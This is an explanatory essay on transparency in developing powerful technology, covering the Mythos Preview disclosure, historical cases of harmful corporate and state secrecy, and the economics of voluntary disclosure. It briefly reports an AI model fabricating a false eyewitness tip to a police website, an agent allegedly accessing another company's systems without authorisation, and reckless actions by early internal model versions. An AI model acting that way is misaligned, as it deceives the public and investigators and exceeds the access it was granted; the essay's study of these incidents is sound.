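# Transparency in the Development of Powerful Technology, and Whether It Can Be Complete Worldwide

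## What transparency of technological development means

Transparency in the development of a technology means that people outside a project can learn what its developer is building, how, and with what known risks. The developer may be a company, a laboratory or a state programme. Outsiders may be almost anyone, and they rarely want to know the same things. A case from the spring of 2026 involves most of the relevant parties.

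On February 24, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model far better than the company's earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The public learned of the model by accident on March 26, when Fortune (2026) reported on descriptions of it that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable data store. Anthropic published its official account on April 7 in the *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities, tests and misbehavior. The company decided against general release and let a limited group of partners who maintain important software use the model for cybersecurity only.

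Most of the public wanted to know whether such a model existed, roughly what it could do, and who had it, while an outside evaluator needed access to the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

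A regulator has to know whether a product threatens the people it answers for and whether the developer is obeying the law. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would secure access if it needed to once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. By June 1, Anthropic was preparing to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Officials in China worried that someone might use the model against them and resented being unable to get it, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Rival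 states most want to know what a technology can do to them and who is using it against them, but the other side has the most reason to withhold that information.

### Four words that are easy to run together

Disclosure is the act of giving information to the public, a regulator, an evaluator or another state, and transparency is the condition that may result. The March leak made the Mythos project more transparent although Anthropic had not meant to disclose anything. A developer can also disclose information without becoming more transparent. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, which draws largely on public finance, Heald (2022) distinguishes nominal transparency, where an organisation complies with the reporting rules, from effective transparency, where an audience can get the information, understand it and use it. An organisation that learns to score well on nominal transparency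 while its effective transparency declines creates what Heald calls a transparency illusion. It can do this, sometimes deliberately, by releasing a very large volume of information.

Openness means releasing the technology itself, such as code, designs or model weights, so that others can use it. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. Mythos Preview was fairly transparent in some respects but hardly open. Conversely, a company can publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Training data is an especially murky part of the industry, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), and many companies do not share even a model's size or basic design.

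Verification means checking a disclosed claim without having to trust whoever made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. The British tests were an evaluation, but they also served to verify Anthropic's claim of a jump in hacking ability, since the institute ran its own exercises. Its published results have no bearing on other claims in the system card, such as what data went into the model or when staff began to use it.

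Three more terms come from AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the best, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts specialised models. Neither work sets a fixed compute threshold. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release.

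Internal deployment matters for transparency because outsiders see little of it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. They acknowledge that they had little information about current practice. Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card.

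### What there is to know, and who might know it

Seven kinds of information come up repeatedly: a project's existence, goals, capabilities, methods, safety measures, known failures, and incidents. A known failure is a weakness the developer has found, while an incident is an event in which something went wrong or nearly did.

Who should receive each kind is a separate question. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "institutional transparency" by what organisations disclose publicly, which excludes anything a developer tells a regulator in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with confidential reporting. It proposes that developers give details of development and deployment only to governments, and share information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, independent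 experts and other developers that also report. Its categories are broader than the seven kinds, so the match in the table is approximate.

| Kind of information | What the public had learned about Mythos Preview by April 7, 2026 | Recipients proposed by Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there was such a model, through a leak 30 days after internal use began | Governments |
| Goals | Cyber defence with selected partners; lessons for later models | Governments |
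| Capabilities | Test scores; an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Governments; for dangerous capabilities, also experts and other developers |
| Methods | A few paragraphs: public and private data, data generated by other models, further training towards Anthropic's stated values | Governments |
| Safety measures | A 24-hour review before wide internal use; limits on what partners may do | Governments, experts, other developers |
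| Known failures | Problems in Anthropic's own safety processes, found after staff had used the model | Governments, experts, other developers |
| Incidents | A few reckless actions by early internal versions | Governments, experts, other developers |

The rows overlap more than they appear to. Kolt and colleagues concede that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and part of what makes the model capable, and they are unsure whether to share it with everyone on the list or only with governments. Much of the difficulty in sharing safety information comes from this kind of overlap.

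### Openness as a set of dimensions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point a decade earlier. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) lists several things that people may mean by an "open" AI project: open source code, open science, open data, or openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. This use of "open" covers more than releasing the technology itself, and the last few items are closer to transparency. Each item is a separate dimension and a matter of degree. Bostrom compares openness to a vector, a list of separate values, though in everyday talk people treat it as either present or absent.

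As an example of extreme openness, Bostrom imagines a laboratory with always-on webcams and microphones, so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings or even join them. No leading developer was close to this, including those known for publishing freely. A laboratory could also be open in a quite different way, by lending out employees as consultants who share their know-how with groups working on similar problems.

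Because transparency has several dimensions, there may be no answer to which of two projects is more open. If one laboratory publishes its code but hides its plans, and another does the opposite, ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give code and plans. A developer can also choose how open to be on each dimension separately. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) divides the information into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board), then subdivides the technical part. A developer could release the code for a system's objective function, which defines what the system is trying to achieve, and keep back the optimisation code that makes it good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge the system's aim without being able to build it. The choice of dimension matters if, as Bostrom argues, some kinds of openness would tighten a race between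 developers and others probably would not.

### Four tests for full transparency

Full transparency means prompt and checkable access to everything relevant about a project. Any arrangement that claims to be fully transparent can be judged by what it discloses, to whom, how soon, and whether the information can be checked.

Scope concerns whether access covers all seven kinds of information, and in how much depth. Heald distinguishes event transparency, which covers results, from process transparency, which covers how an organisation reached them. Process transparency covers both procedure and operation. A university may publish its rules for marking examinations (procedure) without publishing what each marker gave each script and how the markers settled their differences (operation). For an AI developer, the procedure would be the written policy on when to release a model, and the operation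 would include who objected and what answer they got. "Everything relevant" does not include employees' medical records, but someone has to decide what is relevant. If the developer decides alone, it can fail the test of scope without anyone noticing.

There is no single right answer to who should receive information about a technology, so "full transparency" has to specify "to whom". Existing commitments already give different recipients different levels of detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes one that AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which combines public reporting with further detail for trusted actors such as the developer's home government. Recipients also have to be able to use the information, and most of the people a frontier model might put at risk could learn nothing from its weights.

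Heald contrasts transparency in retrospect with transparency in real time. Company accounts are the model for the first. A period ends, the accountants take some months, and the company answers questions and then returns to its work. In real time, questions can come at any point, which Heald suspects disrupts work more and tempts people to make things look better for those watching. Delay can also cause problems. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts how Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published safety test results, so for a while outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any tests. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues there that disclosure should come soon after a developer notices a new capability, and that waiting until release is too late. "Prompt" can sensibly be read as soon enough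 for the recipient to act on the information, which may mean days for a dangerous capability and a year for a description of company structure.

Checkability is the hardest of the four to meet. Even the always-on cameras would not fully meet it, because a viewer watching people talk could not tell whether the conversation that mattered had moved to another room. Brundage and colleagues treat checkability as a matter of degree, with four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. Checks also have to be repeated because, as they observe, developers keep changing their systems,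 and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Three strengths

Arrangements for transparency come in three strengths, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

The strongest standard is full transparency to the public, under which anyone could promptly learn everything relevant and check it. This is the closest in spirit to the "open world" that the physicist Niels Bohr urged on the United Nations in 1950. "Anyone" has to include rival states, competitors and criminals, because information cannot be published only to the well-meaning. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call the underlying difficulty the copy problem. Once someone has shared information, the recipient can generally use it in any way that law and custom do not punish.

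Full transparency to authorised inspectors keeps the same scope, timing and checkability but limits the recipients to people bound by confidentiality. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose come close to this, though access would depend on each audit's purpose. Auditors could examine a model's internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and could interview staff. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else a summary or a redacted version. The public then gets a conclusion without most of the evidence, and has to trust the inspectors instead of the developer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It is worse between states, because a clean result from a British government institute may reassure a British hospital but is unlikely to satisfy an official in Beijing.

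The weakest form is sufficient transparency: access to just enough information to check a named rule or claim. It draws on what Trask and colleagues call structured transparency, in which people first decide who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with it, and then design the flow of information to match. Their best example is the bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents. A driver's licence, by contrast, reveals more than is needed. A doorman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough, but the card also shows a name, an address and an exact date of birth. The customer could cut out the date and show only that, but no doorman would accept it. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem, because the one fact is hard to believe without the others around it.

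An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector could work out whether a developer had crossed that threshold from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, without finding out what the model learned or how. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach it in about 289 days. But the inspector would need to be able to trust those figures and be sure that the developer used no other chips, and the records that would prove this may well contain the methods the developer wants to protect.

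How much transparency is sufficient depends on the rule being checked. If a rule says that every model must pass a safety review before staff may use it, an inspector would want the dated record of the review and the date of first use. A figure for compute would not help. Checking a rule that a model must not give real help to someone building a biological weapon requires much more, because no single record can show compliance and somebody has to test the model.

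## How secrecy in development causes harm

How much transparency is worth asking for depends partly on how much harm secrecy does. When a developer hides something and people later get hurt, the secrecy contributed to the harm only if someone outside the project would have been able and willing to do something useful with the information. That seems clear in some well-documented cases, but in others the people with the power to act already knew enough and did little.

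### Hazards that the developer knows about

The oil company Exxon was studying global warming by the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's documents from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists built or ran, usually with academic co-authors. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

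Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the warming that followed by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections met this standard, or 10 of 12 if each graph or table counts once instead of each emissions scenario separately, which gives their range of 63 to 83%. In public, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

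Releasing the memos in 1982 might not have changed climate policy, because the main obstacle was probably a lack of will. Governments did not need the memos to foresee warming. Supran and colleagues also found that academic and government models from the same decades projected the same warming within the margin of error, and five of the twelve Exxon documents were journal papers that anyone could read. But outsiders lacked proof that the company's own scientists accepted the science it was disputing. With the memos, a journalist could have made Raymond's claim much harder to sustain, which might have weakened the opposition to climate policy somewhat, though how much is guesswork.

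The makers of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, fabric treatments and firefighting foam, had information about their toxicity that outsiders lacked. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) draws on 39 once-secret documents concerning DuPont, which made Teflon, and 3M, which made Scotchgard. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist found that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 the company's laboratory had judged a PFAS compound called C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose of a closely related salt.

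The companies then asked about workers' pregnancies. Of the eight at DuPont during the period they examined, two had produced babies with eye defects. Eight pregnancies are far too few to establish a cause, but the defects were a good reason to investigate further. DuPont moved women out of areas where they might be exposed to C8, and in 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects. The public had to wait until 2011 for an authoritative finding that C8 harms people, which came from a panel of scientists that DuPont had to fund under a legal settlement.

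Earlier disclosure would probably have helped. When a West Virginia water utility told its customers in 2000 that their drinking water contained C8, it had little other information and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's exposure guidelines protected their health. Outside scientists had published little either. Of the 595 papers on PFAS toxicity up to 2002 that Gaber and colleagues found, only 66 appeared before 1980. 3M's researchers had detected PFAS in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, but the companies did little to follow up.

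US law already required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about substantial risks from their chemicals, but DuPont insisted in 1991 that it had nothing to report. The EPA took action in 2004, and DuPont later settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. The total was less than 2% of one year's revenue from the chemical.

Regulators were also slow to act once the evidence was public. From the 1980s on, journals published animal studies showing liver damage and tumours, and some researchers warned in print of a severe health risk. Yet the United States still had no enforceable federal limit on any PFAS chemical in 2023, when Gaber and colleagues published their findings. A reasonable guess is that disclosure in the 1970s would have protected factory workers and people living nearby many years sooner, but would have brought national rules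 forward by fewer years.

### Selective publication

A company can also mislead people by publishing only its good results, even if it hides no particular hazard. Records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offer a rare way to measure the effect. Drug companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and submit the results, good or bad. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for each of the 74 trials that the FDA had on file for 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients in all.

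| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (does not apply) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The average effect size, which is the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% higher. Eleven of the trials appeared positive because the journal article emphasised another favourable result and played down or omitted the one that the company had named in advance as the main test. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of the unpublished trials the companies had withheld and how many the journals had rejected, so some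 of the distortion may not be due to secrecy by developers.

The decision to approve the drugs would very likely have been the same. *In the Literature* (2009) points out that the FDA's reviewers had the full data, while the doctors who prescribed the drugs did not. A commentator in Slate saw no evidence that the old procedures had misled the FDA, and according to Psychiatric News, all 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner's team included the unpublished trials. Any harm more likely came from prescribing. Some doctors and patients presumably chose a drug because they thought it worked better than it does, but Turner and colleagues did not try to count them. Much of the missing information was not strictly secret, since researchers had obtained the FDA's reviews of the older drugs through freedom of information requests, but few practising doctors would have done that. In Heald's terms,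 there was much more nominal transparency than effective transparency.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules can work, at least when somebody has a complete list of trials to check against. Medical journals and regulators began to require registration of trials in 2005, and a US law of 2007 required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeats the earlier analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published 7 of 15 negative trials with their results faithfully reported, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs, and the inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The improvement was uneven. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones. The newer trials were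 also about three times as large, and a before-and-after comparison of so few drugs cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

### A hidden accident

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, and the wind carried them south over houses and a ceramics factory. Medical and weather records confirm the year, although *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives it as 1982. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter, according to people from the Soviet weapons programme cited in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

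The military did not inform the civilian authorities or the public, according to the newspaper Dawn, and hospitals learned only that they should prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. Doctors became alarmed about a cluster of sudden deaths on April 7 and 8. A pathologist recognised the signs of anthrax at an autopsy on April 10, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, blames secrecy for the delay and judges that the public health response, though well organised, came too late to help most victims.

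*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died. The earliest dated death was on April 8, so a warning on the day of the leak would have given doctors nearly a week before it. The most common incubation period in the fatal cases was nine or ten days, and antibiotics can prevent the disease in people who have inhaled spores but are not yet ill.

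But the delay in diagnosis does not account for all the deaths. The list gives a date of onset for 50 of the people who died, and 27 of them fell ill on April 12 or later, after the laboratory had confirmed anthrax. For them the false explanation may have mattered more than the late diagnosis. Officials blamed infected meat. They burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and gave preventive antibiotics only to patients' households, although the people in danger were those who had been downwind of the facility on one particular day. Officials also offered vaccination across the district from mid-April, but it is unclear how much a vaccine helps after exposure.

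Treating everyone at risk would have been feasible. Guillemin estimates that about 5,000 people were in the path of the spores. After the 2001 anthrax mailings in the US, about as many workers at postal facilities and a media company received antibiotics. Eight people at those sites developed inhalational anthrax. A statistical analysis estimated that nine more would have without the drugs, according to CIDRAP's *Without prophylactic antibiotics, anthrax cases among three groups might have doubled* (2002). Prompt disclosure in Sverdlovsk would therefore very probably have saved lives, if someone at the facility realised in time that spores had escaped. The vague warning to hospitals suggests that someone did, though when is uncertain.

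Secrecy also delayed any correction for 13 years. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and Soviet officials kept blaming contaminated meat. In 1988 Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, called that explanation "completely plausible". President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the accident, did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB had the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped after the accident, but that the military moved the laboratories to another region and continued the work.

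Medical estimates put the incubation period of inhaled anthrax at two to six days, but one of the Sverdlovsk victims had died after an incubation of 43 days. That would be important to know for anyone deciding how long to keep exposed people on antibiotics.

### A mistaken belief about a rival

Secrecy can also do harm by leading a state to overestimate its rival. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and the German project shrank to research on reactors. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that American uncertainty about Germany's progress is part of the reason the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. Their example is the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations by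 the project's scientists made this look very improbable, but some of them kept worrying until after the first test, in July 1945.

In 1939, Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a German atomic bomb seriously. Newsweek quoted him in 1947 as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

This is stronger evidence about Einstein than about the American government. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, and Germany surrendered the following May. The American project continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August. By then the government had other reasons to want it. The same news might have made more difference in 1942, before the Americans had spent most of the money.

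But it is hard to see how disclosure could have worked in wartime. Germany had no reason to reveal its weakness, and the Americans would have suspected a trick, so only evidence they could check themselves would have reassured them. Disclosure could also have made the Americans less careful if it had shown that Germany was close behind, since in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formal model a state that finds its rival close behind cuts back sharply on safety.

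### Slow detection and slow disclosure

In the cases so far, somebody knew and kept quiet, but with AI the developer may not know either. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

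The false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia did little damage, because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

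Delays in detecting a problem and delays in reporting it need different remedies. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days after it happened. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published a report on October 9. A law requiring the company to notify the police within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the total wait only from 81 days to 73. Most of the delay came before discovery, and only closer monitoring of what the model was doing could have shortened that part. Anthropic did end the testing process and add a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). DuPont, by contrast, had detected the toxicity of C8 by 1970, and nearly all the delay came afterwards.

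More transparency might have helped indirectly. The police had the tip in their records but could not tell that a model had written it. If the model had identified itself, or if Anthropic had told website owners about the tests, someone might have noticed in July. A company that has to report the incidents it finds may look harder for them, to avoid the embarrassment of an outsider finding them first. But it may also look less hard, since it need not report what it has not found. Delay will not always do so little harm. That same summer, an OpenAI agent allegedly got into the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without authorisation.

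### Projects that the public has not heard of

Secrecy can matter even if nobody has been hurt, because people cannot debate whether a project should go ahead if they do not know it exists. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two AI governance researchers quoted in Transformer, call deliberation about regulation "simply impossible" when the public and even many experts have no idea what developers are building. They are referring to AI, where developers may not have released their most capable models.

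People can make rules for a kind of project without knowing about each instance, as states did when they agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed that ban and then expanded its programme in secret. Because the plant's work was secret, the people of Sverdlovsk could not object to biological weapons being made in their city or ask whether it was legal.

The events after they found out give Kokotajlo and Ball some support. In 1990, as censorship loosened under Mikhail Gorbachev, Russian journalists began to publish articles demanding an investigation of the outbreak. Within two years Yeltsin had promised pensions to the victims' families and ordered Russia to comply with the 1972 convention. However, the Soviet Union had collapsed in between, so the articles may not have been the main cause. The results were also incomplete. The families had apparently still not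 received the increased pensions by 2001, according to Wampler and Blanton, and in 1998 a general at the defence ministry was still denying that the military had caused the outbreak.

### Why nobody can add up the cost

There is no good way to measure the total harm from secrecy and compare it with the harm that disclosure might do, because the known cases are the ones that came out, often by luck. Journalists uncovered the Exxon memos in 2015. All 39 PFAS documents come from the lawsuits of one attorney, Robert Bilott, and Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is small. The investigators in Sverdlovsk depended on the end of the Soviet Union, and on a pathologist, Faina Abramova, who had hidden notes and tissue samples from the KGB.

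Estimating the total number of cases from the known ones requires knowing what share of secrets come out. Ten known cases would imply twenty in total if half of all secrets come out, but a thousand if only one in a hundred does. Nobody can tell from the ten cases alone which share is right. The hidden cases may also be quite different from the known ones. A secret that leads to deaths and lawsuits is probably more likely to surface, so the typical hidden case may be milder. But developers have the most reason to guard the worst secrets.

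Even in a known case, the harm from secrecy is much harder to measure than the harm from the technology. When Gaber and colleagues added up the personal injury claims over C8, they had reached $670.7 million for more than 3,500 people. That money was for illness, and some of those people would have fallen ill even if DuPont had published everything in 1970. The harm from secrecy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with disclosure, and the latter can't be observed. Gaber and colleagues suggest that models of the cost of delay could help. Such a model would have to assume how quickly regulators would have acted on the information, and their record on PFAS is consistent with very different assumptions.

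Secrecy can also make the harm look larger than it was. The first reports from Sverdlovsk, in a Russian émigré newspaper, put the deaths in the thousands. US analysts and Meselson later disagreed about whether pounds of spores had escaped or less than a gram. Secrecy's benefits are also easy to undercount, because a disaster it averted, for instance by keeping a weapon design from someone who would have used it, leaves no victims to count.

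The antidepressant trials are the exception because the FDA had a list of them before anyone knew their results. Turner and colleagues could therefore work out what share of the unfavorable results had not been published. Even that list covered only trials that companies meant to use in an application to the FDA. Nobody keeps a comparable list of the hazards that companies discover in their own laboratories, or of accidents at military sites.

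## Why companies keep development secret

A chemical company whose products had passed every toxicity test would gain by publishing the results, because customers would pay more for products they knew to be safe. Customers might then become suspicious of companies that published nothing. Economists have extended this reasoning to argue that companies should end up revealing their secrets even if no law forces them to.

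### Why secrecy ought to collapse

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim. Milgrom showed that the buyer should assume the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. The economist Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

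Suppose many firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers will pay one unit for each point of quality. Each firm knows its own figure. If every firm is silent, buyers can only assume the average, 50. A firm at 90 loses 40 units by staying silent, so it discloses, and so does every other firm above 50. The remaining firms average 25, and buyers who realise this will pay only 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the worst firm is left, which has nothing to gain either way. Economists call this unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes firms disclosing one at a time, in order from the best news to the worst, until none is silent.

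Industries often oppose laws that require disclosure. In 1998, for instance, the National Restaurant Association in the US strongly opposed a rule requiring every restaurant in Los Angeles County to display a hygiene grade. If firms already disclosed such information voluntarily, these laws would change almost nothing, and few firms would bother to oppose them.

### What stops it

The argument assumes that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that it costs every firm 20 points. A firm at 40 would then keep 20 after disclosing. If all the firms below 40 stay silent, they average 20, so buyers pay 20 for a silent firm's product and the firm at 40 does equally well either way. Firms above 40 do better by disclosing and firms below 40 by staying silent, so none has a reason to change. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so if disclosure costs more than 50 points, even the best firm stays silent.

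A firm may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold even information whose release would not hurt the business, such as a forecast of annual earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether the managers have the information at all. Suppose that half of all firms have no test result to show, and that buyers know this proportion but not which firms they are. For every 100 firms without a result, which average 50, there are 100 with one. If those with results below some cut-off *t* stay silent, there are *t* of them, with an average of *t*/2. Buyers will pay the average of everyone who is silent, and a firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

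*t* = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*)

The cut-off is about 41. Firms with results below it can stay silent and pass for firms that have no results, and 41 of every 141 silent firms are hiding a result. If only one firm in ten lacks a result, the cut-off falls to about 24. Google was in a similar position to the silent firms in the weeks between releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and publishing its safety results.

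Learning that a test took place can therefore help, even if the result stays secret. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, presents a model in which firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information.

A rule that makes firms publish every test result they have can discourage testing. In the example where half of all firms have no result, a firm that runs a test can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so testing raises its expected earnings from 41 to about 59, before it pays for the test. Under the rule, buyers would know that a silent firm had not tested, and they would pay 50 for its product. A tested product would also sell for 50 on average, so firms that tested only to impress buyers would stop. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the tests as well as their publication.

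Some buyers infer nothing from a firm's silence. If half of all buyers assume that a silent firm is average, the other half draw the right inference, and the price settles midway between what the two groups would pay, then firms below about 33 stay silent. If nobody draws the inference, firms below 50 do. Doctors who read about antidepressants in journals probably didn't draw it, since few would have thought less of a drug because of trials they had never heard of.

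Audiences may also want opposite things. A report that a model refuses most requests about hacking might please a bank but put off a security researcher. A risk-averse firm that does not know who will be reading may prefer to stay silent, which CLS Blue Sky Blog calls safest.

### What AI developers stand to lose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they publish about their main models and recorded the reasons some gave for withholding information. On 27 of the 100 points, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary and was kept private to protect the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons.

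Google declined to say how much compute it had used. It argued that rivals could combine this figure with the number of parameters, the model's architecture and a summary of the training data to work out its approach, and that attackers might do the same to find weaknesses. This is a fairly convincing argument against publishing a full technical description, but it is less convincing for the compute figure alone. The research group Epoch publishes outside estimates of the compute behind leading models, so Google's rivals can presumably make their own.

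Rivals also learn from one another in ways that the public cannot. Bostrom calls the movement of staff and interns an important way that ideas spread. An engineer who changes jobs may bring along much of what their old employer refuses to publish. Secrecy may therefore keep the public uninformed more than it holds back competitors.

Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner keeps it secret. If an engineer takes a company's secret training method to a rival, a court can order the rival to stop using it. But the company permanently loses this protection if it publishes the method. Since it can still publish later if it waits, a cautious lawyer will advise waiting whenever the value of a piece of information is unclear.

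A patent gives its owner about 20 years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention. That suits an invention that anyone can see in the finished product. But an AI developer could rarely tell whether a rival was using its patented training method, so it will often prefer to keep the method secret.

Trade-secret law gives a company a much weaker reason to refuse an inspection than to refuse publication. A secret normally keeps its legal protection when the company shows it to a regulator or evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Disputes therefore tend to be about what reaches the public, such as how much a company may black out in a document it is legally required to publish, or what an evaluator's report may contain.

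Copyright gives companies another reason for secrecy, because anyone who wants to sue can use a list of the books and articles in a model's training data as evidence. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies published nothing on any of five basic points about their training data, such as its size and the languages in it, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. IBM uses this difference in its marketing, telling business customers that some competing models were trained on pirated data. Unravelling should begin this way, with the company that has the best news disclosing first, but the others have not followed, perhaps because some of them have more to lose from a lawsuit than from customers' suspicion.

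Google also said it keeps its data sources private for security, because someone who knew them could plant harmful material there for the model to learn from. But security doesn't always justify secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic both publish a reasonable account of how they protect their model weights from theft, even though both cite security when they decline to answer other questions.

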